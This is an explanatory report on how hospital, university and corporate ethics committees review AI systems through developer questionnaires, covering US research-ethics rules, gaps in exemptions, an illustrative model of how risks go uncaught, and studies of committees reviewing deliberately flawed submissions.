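# Can non-technical ethics committees review AI systems through questionnaires?

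## Who reviews AI systems, and what a review questionnaire asks

An ethics committee is a standing body that approves, advises on or refuses projects on ethical grounds. Hospitals and universities have run them for decades to protect research participants, and some companies have set up their own. These committees now also have to judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a program that reads chest scans, a chatbot that answers patients' questions, or a score that ranks patients for extra care. Most committee members have never built such a system. They often judge it from a structured questionnaire, which is a fixed set of questions that the developer answers. A checklist is a questionnaire with tick-box answers. The completed form is a developer self-report, meaning that it comes from the people who build, sell or study the system and nobody else has checked it. A committee catches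 a risk when it identifies a real risk before harm occurs and gets the project changed, limited or stopped as a result. It is unclear how often committees catch risks when they review by questionnaire.

The American system of research ethics review grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to observe the disease. Congress held hearings, and the National Research Act of 1974 established institutional review boards (IRBs), the US form of research ethics committee. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) traces the history from there to the Belmont Report, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and then to the Common Rule, the federal regulation that IRBs apply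 today. The Common Rule dates from 1991 and hardly changed until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

### Hospital and university boards

Hospital and university IRBs follow the same membership rule, 45 CFR 46.107 (*IRB membership*, 2020). A board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds, including at least one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not help review it, except to supply information. The board may invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote.

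Committees at large institutions have well over the minimum of five members. Each committee at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) has substantially more than five, according to UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*.

"Non-technical" is a matter of degree. The US Department of Health and Human Services advises institutions to class members as scientists or nonscientists by their training, background and occupation. A cardiologist and a psychologist can both count as scientists, and both may be good at finding flaws in a drug trial, without ever having trained a model. Makridis and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, think many institutional review boards (IRBs) have the infrastructure to vet AI research but often lack people who know the subject. One exception is Emory University, where a radiology professor who also holds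 posts in biomedical informatics and engineering has reviewed for the IRB since 2016. But a quorum is a majority of members including one nonscientist, so a board with a single AI specialist can lawfully approve an AI study when that specialist is away.

Under the Common Rule, as given in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. Hospital and university officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. The board can also suspend a study later if researchers depart from its conditions or if unexpected serious harm follows. Minimal-risk work can go through expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members decide without the full board. They can do everything except refuse a project, which only the full board can do.

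The grounds for approval are in 45 CFR 46.111. Before it approves a study, the board must find that:

- the research design is sound and keeps risks to subjects to a minimum
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the knowledge the study may yield
- the selection of subjects is equitable
- researchers will seek informed consent and document it, unless the board waives this
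- where appropriate, researchers will monitor the data for safety and protect privacy
- vulnerable subjects, such as children, have extra safeguards

Software does not appear in these criteria, but a board can apply them to AI risks. The University of Washington did so in guidance from August 2025. Its IRB considers misleading outputs and overreliance on the software when weighing risk, and biased data or model design when assessing equitable selection.

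Under the same section, however, a board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. This exclusion is fairly easy to apply to a drug trial but harder to apply to AI, because the people whom a biased system would hurt are often future patients who never took part in the study. In *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of a clinical trials textbook, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady observe that IRBs may interpret the exclusion differently, and that it might limit protection against unjust algorithms.

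Hospital and university boards differ mostly in the work they receive. A hospital board sees patient records and studies in which software may affect someone's care. If a federally funded study tests a medical product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, the FDA's human-subject rules may apply as well. A university board sees a wider range of work. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) gives the examples of AI transcription of interviews, chatbots as part of an intervention and AI-generated images used in a study.

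Hospitals and universities also have different gaps in review. The Common Rule covers research, which it defines as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that buys a scan-reading product and uses it for ordinary care is not doing research in that sense, so the rule gives its IRB no role in the decision. At a university, the larger gap is work on data that nobody can readily trace to a person, or that anyone can download.

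Outside the United States, the equivalent body is a research ethics committee. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), finds that most countries have put international research ethics standards into law or regulation, but only some have revised their national guidelines for AI. It also warns that committees may lack the expertise, training and capacity to review AI-related research.

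### Corporate review councils

A corporate review council is a body that a company sets up to review its own AI products or research. The company picks the members, who may be employees, outsiders or both, and decides what the council sees and whether its decisions are binding. The Common Rule does not set these terms, because it covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually does not apply to research that a company funds itself and conducts on its own data, although a company testing a medical device on people may still need an IRB under the FDA's rules.

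A council therefore lacks the two protections that matter most to an IRB. No regulation guarantees it an outside member or stops executives from going ahead after it objects. It also can't review anything the company chooses not to submit. WHO notes that health research with AI may take place entirely in the private sector, where in some settings no independent review applies. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, by Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, examines the difficulties of the IRB model in both industry and academia and recommends adapting it.

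### Why much AI work is exempt

Much AI development never gets a full review, even in a hospital or university with a strong board. There are two separate legal reasons for this, which people often lump together as "exempt".

The first is that the work may involve no "human subject". Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person whom a researcher deals with directly, or whose *identifiable* private information or biological samples the researcher obtains or uses. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. A team can therefore train a model on 100,000 scans stripped of names and record numbers without involving any human subject in the legal sense.

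The second reason is that the rule exempts some studies with human subjects from most of its requirements. One exemption covers research on identifiable data that are publicly available. Another covers research in which the investigator records information so that nobody can readily trace it to a person, and doesn't contact or re-identify anyone. A further exemption covers research on health records that federal privacy law already protects. An IRB or privacy board may still have to decide whether researchers can use those records without patients' authorization, but that decision is about privacy and doesn't address whether the resulting model works.

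The logic made sense when the main danger of research on old records was exposing private information, but it fits AI less well. Removing names doesn't stop a model from failing on older women. AI also weakens the premise that the data is anonymous, since the Congressional Research Service reports concern that new technologies make re-identification easier. Federal agencies are supposed to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. The University of Washington has already changed its own reading of "human subject" so that some AI research on de-identified data now needs IRB review.

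WHO accepts that many exempt studies raise ethical concerns, but it fears that the volume of fast AI research could overwhelm committees if their mandate grew. US policy is moving towards less review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule with wider exemptions for some low-risk research. PRIM&R, a US research ethics association, listed the revision as an upcoming proposed rule in its tracker, *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, in July 2026.

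### Four technical ideas

A reader needs only a little vocabulary to follow what the questionnaires are after.

*Training data* are the examples from which a model learns. A program that detects lung tumours learns patterns associated with cancer from many scans with known diagnoses. If few of those scans came from women, it has few examples from which to learn any patterns specific to women.

*Subgroup performance* is how accurate a system is for a particular group rather than on average. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. The tool is right for 855 of the 900 (95%) and for 65 of the 100 (65%). That makes 920 of the 1,000 overall, so the developer can truthfully write "92% accurate" on a form. Nobody could work out the 65% from that figure. Makridis and colleagues similarly note that an AI tool can beat current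 practice on average and still do worse for groups that already fare badly.

*External validation* means testing a system on data from a place or population other than the one it was built on. Developers commonly hold back part of their own data for testing. This is useful, but that data comes from patients at the same hospital, scanned on the same machines, so good results may not hold elsewhere.

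The last idea is *drift*, or change over time. The patients can change while the model stays the same. Makridis and colleagues give the example of a medical centre that begins to attract different patients, for whom nobody has calibrated the tool. The model can also change, because some systems keep learning from new data during use. In either case, an accuracy figure from the day of approval holds for only a limited time.

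### The eight Veterans Affairs questions

The VA runs the largest integrated health system in the United States. Makridis and colleagues wrote eight questions for researchers there to answer alongside the ordinary IRB application. In paraphrase:

1. The applicant states whether the project develops an AI tool, for example by training or validating one on data. If it does, the applicant describes how well the data represent the population that the tool will affect, how the team will limit statistical bias and mistaken attributions of cause, and how it will make sure the tool decides well, including the measures of success.
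2. The applicant lists the data sources and explains how the team constructed its sample, for instance with weights that make it nationally representative.
3. The applicant states whether anyone intends to use the algorithm for commercial profit. If so, and if veterans' data went into it, the applicant describes what the veteran community will get in return.
4. The applicant states whether the training data come from big repositories that mainly hold veterans' data and, if so, how the tool will benefit veterans.
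5. The applicant describes how the team will keep veterans' data private and secure during and after the research, in line with guidance from the information security officer.
6. The applicant describes any decisions or recommendations the tool would make for human subjects, how it reaches them, and their limitations.
7. The applicant describes whether volunteers will learn about the tool through the consent process.
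8. The applicant states whether the tool's decisions will affect participants. If so, the applicant describes the risks and their severity and ticks one of three boxes: the AI informs human decisions, drives them under human oversight, or acts with no oversight.

Someone with no background in AI can read all of these questions, as intended. Some are also well chosen. The first two are about the training data, where many subgroup failures begin, and the last gives a reviewer a quick sense of how much is at stake.

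The questionnaire does not ask for accuracy by subgroup, so in the 92% example a team could describe a representative sample, name a sensible measure of success and never mention the 65%. It also does not ask about drift or require a test at a second site. Most of the answers are descriptions and plans, with no requirement to attach results, and the only safeguard that explicitly extends past the end of the study concerns privacy.

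Many studies do reach a board before they have any results to attach. Makridis and colleagues also meant the questions to start a conversation with researchers, and reviewers in their VA pilot welcomed the questions. This is a good defense for an early study, but a weaker one when a company brings a finished product to a hospital for a trial, because performance figures should exist by then.

Newer forms have not all changed in the same way. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides by the Emory radiologist mentioned above, explains the university's AI form to study teams but is not official policy. That form also has eight screening items, but they cover different topics: whether the study uses advanced AI, whether the model keeps learning during evaluation, what moves between institutions, whether anyone keeps the trained model, whether identifiable health information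 went into it, who receives the outputs, whether they affect decisions about participants, and what leaves the team. None covers how well the training data represent patients.

Huang's focus is narrower because an AI problem becomes the IRB's business when it affects participants and could change what the board requires. If a fixed program outlines tumours on old brain scans and nobody uses the output for care, its errors are mainly a scientific matter. This reading of the Common Rule is hard to fault, but it means that a model's weaknesses may get no ethical scrutiny during the years when they would be easiest to fix. When the stakes are higher, as with a chatbot that gives participants unscripted health advice, an AI expert advises the board, which still makes the decision.

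The University of Washington's review is broader. Its guidance covers accuracy, bias and drift, and its IRB looks for monitoring that would detect errors after a study starts. The IRB generally consults AI specialists once a project moves beyond early exploration. Northeastern University is piloting a shorter form for both exempt and non-exempt applications. Researchers use it to explain risks such as bias or fabricated output and how they will tell participants about the AI.

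### What would count as meaningful review

A committee can use a thorough questionnaire and still conduct a review that lacks substance. Four tests help identify such reviews, and they apply to both IRBs and company councils.

For the committee to see the risk, someone has to notice that "92% accurate" leaves a question unanswered. Whether anyone does depends on the form, on what the developer knows and chooses to write, and on who takes part in the review.

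The Common Rule does not require an IRB to check whether a developer's original answers were true, or to test the software. The IRB may observe the research or send a third party to do so. It must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need confirmation, from someone other than the investigators, that nothing material has changed since the last review.

*Can it change the project?* An IRB plainly can, for anything within its jurisdiction. A corporate council can if the company lets it.

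The Common Rule requires studies that went to the full board to be reviewed again at least once a year. By default, this requirement ends once only data analysis remains, and it doesn't apply to studies eligible for expedited review, which at the University of Washington usually include AI projects in their first two stages. Researchers must still report proposed changes and unanticipated problems, so for much AI development, a second review depends on the developer asking for one. Even where annual review applies, the timing is tight, because WHO puts the shortest path from published AI research to a commercial product at about 12 months.

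## How a risk can be missed between the developer and the committee

Five things have to happen for a committee to address a system's 65% accuracy for one group when the system is described as "92% accurate" overall. The form has to include a question about accuracy by group, the developer has to know the figure, the developer has to state it plainly, a reviewer has to understand what it means, and the committee has to act on it. If any one of these fails, the risk gets through.

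### The arithmetic of five steps

The chance of catching a risk is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(caught) = P(form asks) × P(developer knows) × P(developer states it plainly) × P(reviewer understands) × P(committee acts)

Each factor after the first is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. For example, P(reviewer understands) covers only risks that the developer has stated plainly on the form. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to 100 risks at each step.

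| Step | Chance of success (invented) | Risks lost here | Risks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form asks about the risk | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| The developer knows of it | 0.6 | 36 | 54 |
| The developer states it plainly | 0.7 | 16 | 38 |
| A reviewer sees what the answer means | 0.5 | 19 | 19 |
| The committee acts | 0.8 | 4 | 15 |

The committee catches about 15%. No single step looks hopeless, and the worst is a coin toss, but the losses compound.

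If the hospital finds reviewers who understand every answer, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the total doubles to about 30%. The hospital could instead keep its lay reviewers and pay for an audit, in which someone other than the developer examines the system, its data or its results. If the auditor finds and reports 85% of the risks the form covers, 0.85 replaces the 0.42 for the developer knowing and stating a risk (0.6 × 0.7), and the total is about 31%. Doing both gives about 61%.

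In this example, the two reforms raise the total by almost the same number of percentage points, and each adds twice as many once the other is in place. The gains are similar only because of the numbers used here. If reviewers already understood 80% of the answers, perfect reviewers would raise the total only from 24% to 30%, while the audit would raise it to 49%.

Even a committee that understood every answer and always acted would catch only 38% of risks (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7). Experts who only read the form cannot recover what the developer does not know.

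Real committees can ask follow-up questions, and these can add to what the developer knows. An expert who sees "92% accurate" may ask for the figures by group, and the developer may then have to test for them. An expert with the power to demand new evidence is doing part of an auditor's job. The simple model doesn't cover this, because it treats the developer's knowledge as fixed.

The model can also mislead when its inputs come from separate studies, one estimating what developers know and another what reviewers understand. Suppose half of all risks are obvious, and developers know of 90% of them and reviewers understand 80% of the answers about them. For the other half, which are subtle, the rates are 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the committee now catches about 36% of the obvious risks and 3% of the subtle ones, or about 20% overall. Multiplying the averages gave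 15%, which understates the overall rate but greatly overstates the rate for subtle risks.

The model also gives trivial and lethal risks equal weight and leaves out the consequences of false alarms. It doesn't cover risks that the developer discloses without being asked, or risks that appear only after approval.

### Unknown, withheld and misunderstood

The committee can miss the 65% in three ways. The team may never have split its results by group, in which case the risk is unknown. It may have split them, seen the 65% and left it out, in which case the risk is withheld. Or it may have reported the figure in words that the reviewer doesn't understand, in which case the answer is misunderstood. These problems need different remedies. Someone has to test for an unknown risk, while a withheld one calls for different incentives or a second source of information. Technical help or a better-worded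 question can fix a misunderstanding.

A committee often can't tell whether a developer didn't know about a risk or withheld it, since the developer may write the same "92% accurate" in either case. Researchers have the same difficulty. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with harms in the AI Incident Database, which is built from news reports. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked video, made up 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned. Privacy and security problems made up 8% of harms and 3% of mentions. Bias and toxic content made up 27% of harms but 44% of mentions.

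Developers write mostly about faults in the model, which they can observe while building it, and much less about what other people might do with it. It is hard to say how much of this reflects ignorance, since a developer may know about fraud and see no reason to mention it, and only 14% of the cards had any section on risk. News reports are also a skewed basis for comparison. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, notes that incident reports favor acute and legally actionable events over slow or private harms. Faked videos attract coverage, so some of the 22% may reflect what journalists choose to report.

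Still, at least part of the gap has an innocent explanation, which is that a developer who tests a model alone won't see much of the harm that arises when other people use it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyzed 499 reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images or other content. Most arose from the way people used the system, and most harmed someone other than the user.

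Developers may also assume that someone else is checking for risks. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it and four said they spent none. Some relied on the IRB application to alert them, and one believed that the committee "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects". But the IRB learns about the system mainly from the researchers, and may trust them to have checked. Under the Common Rule, it is also supposed to leave long-range effects out of the risks it weighs.

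A committee can misunderstand an answer even when the developer is knowledgeable and honest. A form might state that the team "validated the model on 20,000 held-out scans". To an engineer, this means scans set aside from the same collection, but a lay reviewer can easily take it for external validation. A harmless technical phrase can also cause alarm. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, warn that committee members with a poor grasp of the AI tend to overestimate or underestimate ethical problems.

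### What a developer gains by keeping quiet

A developer who reports the 65% can expect questions, more testing and delay, but one who leaves it out faces consequences only if somebody discovers the omission and acts on it. If nobody tests the system, nobody is likely to discover the omission before patients are harmed.

The penalty for a false statement to an ethics committee may also be small. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine and finds few sanctions that could threaten a developer's livelihood. With some national exceptions, software engineers need no licence to practise, and their professional bodies can do little more than expel them. Mittelstadt is writing about codes of ethics, so his comparison doesn't establish the legal penalty for such a statement. An IRB can suspend a study, and a doctor who leads one has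 a medical licence to protect, but the engineer who ran the tests often has no such licence and no direct dealings with the board.

Stiffer penalties for false statements would have a limited effect, because the most damaging answers are often true, as is the claim that the tool is 92% accurate. A better form would ask for accuracy in each group separately, so that a developer could hide a poor result only by leaving a blank or lying. Lay reviewers would need no training to see that 65% accuracy in one group is much lower than 95% in another.

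Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make a legal argument for requesting disclosure. They treat developers and the organizations that deploy AI as agents of the public whose private interests may conflict with the public's. Such agents often defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system. These reasons are sometimes valid and sometimes used to cover up a bad design. Error rates by group reveal neither trade secrets nor how to game the system, so disclosing them does little harm. In Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, a large disparity between groups would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the developer could try to rebut. An ethics committee could adopt this rule fairly easily.

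Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent about risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise them against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can later use the document in court. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent for companies losing cases over internal messages about risk. A review questionnaire asks a developer to go against this advice by describing risks in writing.

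Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk before they have a fix for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* instead favors compulsory documentation that regulators and courts can examine, so that a company with poor records looks worse than its competitors.

Requiring firms to disclose risks can discourage them from looking for those risks. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model firms that can choose how much to find out about their own products. For a given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better, but firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep quiet about bad results. The same holds if firms are liable for harm only when negligent. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm regardless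 of fault, they find that the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome.

This is a theoretical result about consumer products, but the same effect could harm a hospital. In the invented example, developers know of 60% of the risks the form covers and state 70% of those, so the committee reads about 42%. Even if developers perfectly obeyed a duty to disclose known risks, the committee would read about fewer risks than before if the duty discouraged testing so much that developers knew of less than 42% of them. A form can prevent most of this by requiring developers to run the test as well as report the result.

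### The charge of box-ticking

Another objection is that forms make everyone who uses them think less carefully. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often follow only the letter of codes of ethics, "as a 'checklist'", instead of reflecting critically on their work. He cites a meta-analysis in which having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless the organization enforced it and built it into its culture. He also argues that reasonable people disagree about what words such as "fairness" mean. Two developers can both tick "the system is fair" while meaning incompatible things, and the committee can't see the disagreement from their answers.

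This is persuasive about vague items, though the evidence is about codes of conduct. Codes seemed to work when they were enforced, and a questionnaire that a committee reads before giving permission could be a form of enforcement.

In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) mainly found a lack of evidence that practical tools for ethical AI work, though the paper is often cited as a criticism of box-ticking. They screened 4,284 documents and analyzed 17 existing reviews of such tools, including checklists, software and audit methods. Most tools addressed design and development, and few covered monitoring after a system is in use. One review found that none of the tools it examined explained how its makers had ensured validity and reliability. In another, fewer than a third of the tools directly addressed how to evaluate whether their use had succeeded. A hospital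 adopting a checklist therefore usually has no good grounds for believing that it works, although these findings don't prove that checklists dull judgement.

Aucouturier and Grinbaum accept much of the criticism. They developed a checklist for training research ethics committee members in France and South Africa, and they acknowledge that such lists can oversimplify, fit unusual projects badly and give a false impression of "clearance" once someone has filled in every box. They reply that the effect depends on how people use the list. In their exercises, trainees go through the whole list for an imaginary project to cover a broad range of issues, then discuss which concerns are serious and what to recommend.

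In *Broadening Ethical and Social Perspectives for AI in Healthcare*, Kinoshita, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Aucouturier and Grinbaum how a committee that has to reach a decision should weigh items with no yes-or-no answer, and pointed to attempts to score ethical concerns numerically. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2026) replied in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training* that a score may help people reach consensus but must never be the final word, and that the checklist does not replace ethical reflection. In their experience, a one-hour session is usually enough to list five to ten questions relevant to a given project.

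Prégent and Grinbaum have since narrowed the claim further in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026). They offer their newer checklist to help users work out where to begin, and leave it incomplete so that users have to add to it.

The defense that checklists prompt discussion holds when several people go through the list and argue about it together. In a review by questionnaire, the developer fills in the form alone, and the committee may first see it with the boxes already ticked. A checklist can improve the questions reviewers ask and perhaps their understanding of the answers, but it can't supply measurements the developer never made. Busy committees may also skip the discussion that the defense depends on.

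### What forms can do before anyone reads them

The chain leaves out the strongest argument for questionnaires, which is that they can prompt developers to fix problems before the committee's review. A developer who knows that the form will ask about accuracy by group may run the test months earlier, find the 65%, collect more scans and submit a better tool.

Counting only the risks the committee catches would make this success look like a failure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers fix 20 of the 100 risks before they apply, and that the committee catches its usual 15% of the remaining 80. The committee then catches 12 risks, down from 15, but together the developers and the committee have dealt with 32, more than twice as many as before.

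Do and colleagues' interviews with researchers give this argument some support. The researchers thought about unintended consequences only when something required it, such as a grant application, an IRB application or a conference's ethics statement. Several wanted more structure, and one said a checklist would help researchers confirm that they had been thorough.

Thinking about a risk doesn't fix it, though, and other interviewees called the conference and grant statements superficial. One complained that the statements make people consider consequences while writing, when they should do so while designing the study. The clearest early intervention in the interviews came from a supervisor rather than a form. A student recalled that, near the start of his PhD, his supervisor rejected a research idea because it could have harmful uses.

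The deterrent also depends on the form's questions and on who reviews the answers. A developer can answer "Have you considered bias?" in a sentence without opening the data, but has to take a measurement to answer "What is the accuracy for women over 70?" A developer who expects reviewers to miss the meaning of the answer has less reason to fix anything, so weak reviewers do more harm than the 19 risks they miss in the table. The whole argument is open to abuse, because someone can defend even a bad form by claiming that it prompted improvements that left no record. A hospital could test for the effect by adding a question and comparing the systems developers submit before and after.

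### What lay members can judge

Nothing so far explains why a committee should have any non-technical members. If a risk is most likely to be missed because members don't understand what they are told, a hospital might appoint engineers instead.

Some of the decisions require more than engineering knowledge. For example, a tumour detector with an adjustable threshold might miss 5 tumours in every 100 and send 200 healthy people for a biopsy at one setting, but miss 15 and send 60 at another. An engineer can produce both sets of numbers, but knowing how to train a model doesn't help decide which set is better, or whether it is acceptable for most of the missed tumours to be in one group of patients. These decisions affect who bears the errors, often people who had no part in choosing the system. The harm in Li and colleagues' incidents mostly fell on people other than the user, which suggests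 that this is common.

Whether a system should exist is a similar question. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, had a separate category for people who felt that AI was unnecessary or shouldn't be used for resolving legal conflicts. Better accuracy would not obviously answer that objection. Mittelstadt warns that treating ethical problems as design flaws leaves them to technical experts and keeps them out of democratic decision-making. He also observes that most AI ethics initiatives largely do not question the legitimacy of particular applications or the business interests behind them.

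Technical people can miss risks even when they have the expertise to spot them. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot training sessions in 2026 and noticed that computer scientists sometimes spent most of their time on one technical problem and overlooked others. Participants with legal training looked first at privacy and discrimination, many engineers at robustness and safety, and civil society representatives and policymakers often at discrimination and well-being. These observations were informal and unmeasured, but they are consistent with the idea that a committee with mixed backgrounds notices more risks than one whose members share a background.

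Lay judgement can also be poor. In the same sessions, people new to ethical reasoning tended to take extreme positions, such as that any risk of bias rules a system out. Some deferred to authority, arguing that there is nothing more to worry about if the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor vouches for the AI. A committee member who reasons this way provides very little scrutiny.

Nobody, however good their judgement, can weigh missed tumours against needless biopsies when the only result on the form is "92% accurate". Lay members may be the right people to make the final decision, but that is no reason to make them decide without test results or without someone to explain them.

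## Experiments with checklists and deliberately flawed submissions

Ordinary records don't show how often committees miss risks, because risks that nobody noticed aren't recorded. A researcher who deliberately puts a flaw in a submission knows what the committee should find and can count how often committees find it.

### A fictitious device and three boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, ran the best-known test of this kind. Its investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" products, which normally need the agency's permission before anyone tests them on people. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, wrote a deliberately vague study plan from material on the internet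 and sent it to three independent IRBs, private boards that review research for other organizations.

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a congressional subcommittee that one board had voted seven to none to approve a deliberately flawed study. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this, according to its minutes, as a reason to skip further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The plan also mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked to see the results. It did ask for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, which the investigators wrote using medical websites.

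The other two boards asked for evidence, one for the animal results and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The board that asked for the diagram voted unanimously to reject the plan. The investigators couldn't answer the questions and withdrew.

The two careful boards did not detect the fraud. They stopped the study because the plan lacked evidence that the device was safe, and none of the three boards questioned the fake researcher's CV or counterfeit medical licence. A forger able to invent convincing animal data might have got further. Still, a board that asks for the results behind a claim makes lying much harder, even if it suspects no one.

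Members' credentials did not remove the need for such requests. ProPublica identified the board that approved the fake protocol as Coast IRB, which later admitted it had thought its members' professional standing protected the system. Coast soon announced it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

The investigators also found that one unchecked document can make another seem more credible. They registered a fake IRB with HHS, the federal health department, and named it in an application for an "assurance", a promise to follow the research rules. A company needs an assurance before it can receive federal research money. HHS approved the application. It had three employees handling about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the contents were true. The fake company then put its assurance number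 on its website. Representatives of one of the boards that turned the study down told Kutz's team that the number had made the company more credible.

A hospital committee reading about an AI tool is in a similar position, except that it can often verify fewer of the claims. Coast could have looked up the FDA clearance in a minute, but no public database shows how accurate a hospital's own tumour detector is among older women.

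We can't use the test to estimate how often boards fail in this way. The GAO sent one plan to three boards, which it chose because they asked for relatively little initial paperwork. Even if it had picked them at random, one approval out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 91% for the true approval rate. The test also involved outright fraud, but a form can be misleading without fraud.

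### The same project before several boards

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz ran a larger test with deliberately flawed plans in 1982. They sent three research plans to 32 IRBs at major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a faulty scientific design and an incomplete consent form. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, an appendix to a National Academies book, reports that the boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them. It also reports that a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, but this conflicts with the original paper's abstract, so the number of approvals is uncertain.

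The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job. Huang similarly treats some AI errors as mainly a scientific matter.

More recent comparisons come from the United Kingdom, where the Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees research ethics committees. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 committees whose members did not know that others had received it. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions and would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved it, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

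In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) then analyzed the minutes from that exercise and from two that the HRA had run itself. For each committee, they calculated the share of its themes that were "top themes", meaning themes that about half or more of the committees raised. A committee that raised only top themes would score 100%.

| Project | Committees | Decisions | Average share of top themes |
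|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Feeding premature babies during transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |

In a provisional decision, a committee asks for changes or answers before approval. The committees reviewing the herbal medicine study raised 130 themes, and only eight came up in more than half of the meetings.

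Disagreement limits how many committees can be right. If there was a correct decision on the herbal study, at most nine of the 15 committees made it. But there may not have been one, because reasonable people disagree about opt-out consent. A split over that issue is little evidence of whether committees notice dangers.

The individual themes are more useful. Ten of the 15 committees commented on the risk that the infection would worsen or on how the researchers would detect side effects. Some of the other five may have been satisfied, since the researchers had tried to address safety in their documents. For the sleep boxes, 19 of 20 committees commented on how parents would use the box, but only 11 on where they would put it. Almost every committee raised the obvious issue, but whether a more specific one was raised depended heavily on which committee got the file.

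Much of the remaining comment was about paperwork. In the herbal exercise, 37 of the less common themes concerned the participant information sheet and 11 the consent form. Coast's main request was also about paperwork. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* also summarizes a 1970s survey of 61 American institutions. Boards in that survey changed consent documents and procedures more than anything else, but the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals.

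None of these studies tested AI review, and the British exercises had no planted flaw. In the two that the HRA ran, committees couldn't question the researchers, which they can normally do. Gale and colleagues did answer committees' questions, but only 27 of the 88 committees that the HRA approached agreed to take part, and those 27 may be more confident in their work than the rest.

### What makes a developer notice

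Researchers have also tried to improve what developers notice and write down. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the datasheet, a structured description of a dataset's origin, contents and recommended uses. The experiment appeared as a separate article in 2021.

Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a task from an imaginary jewelry chain, which wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognize repeat thieves and eventually flag suspicious behavior. The engineers received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven randomly chosen engineers also got a datasheet. Everyone then spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and thinking aloud.

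Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The datasheet also disclosed some of the ethical issues, stating that the photographs overrepresented white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a datasheet's author leaves such problems out.

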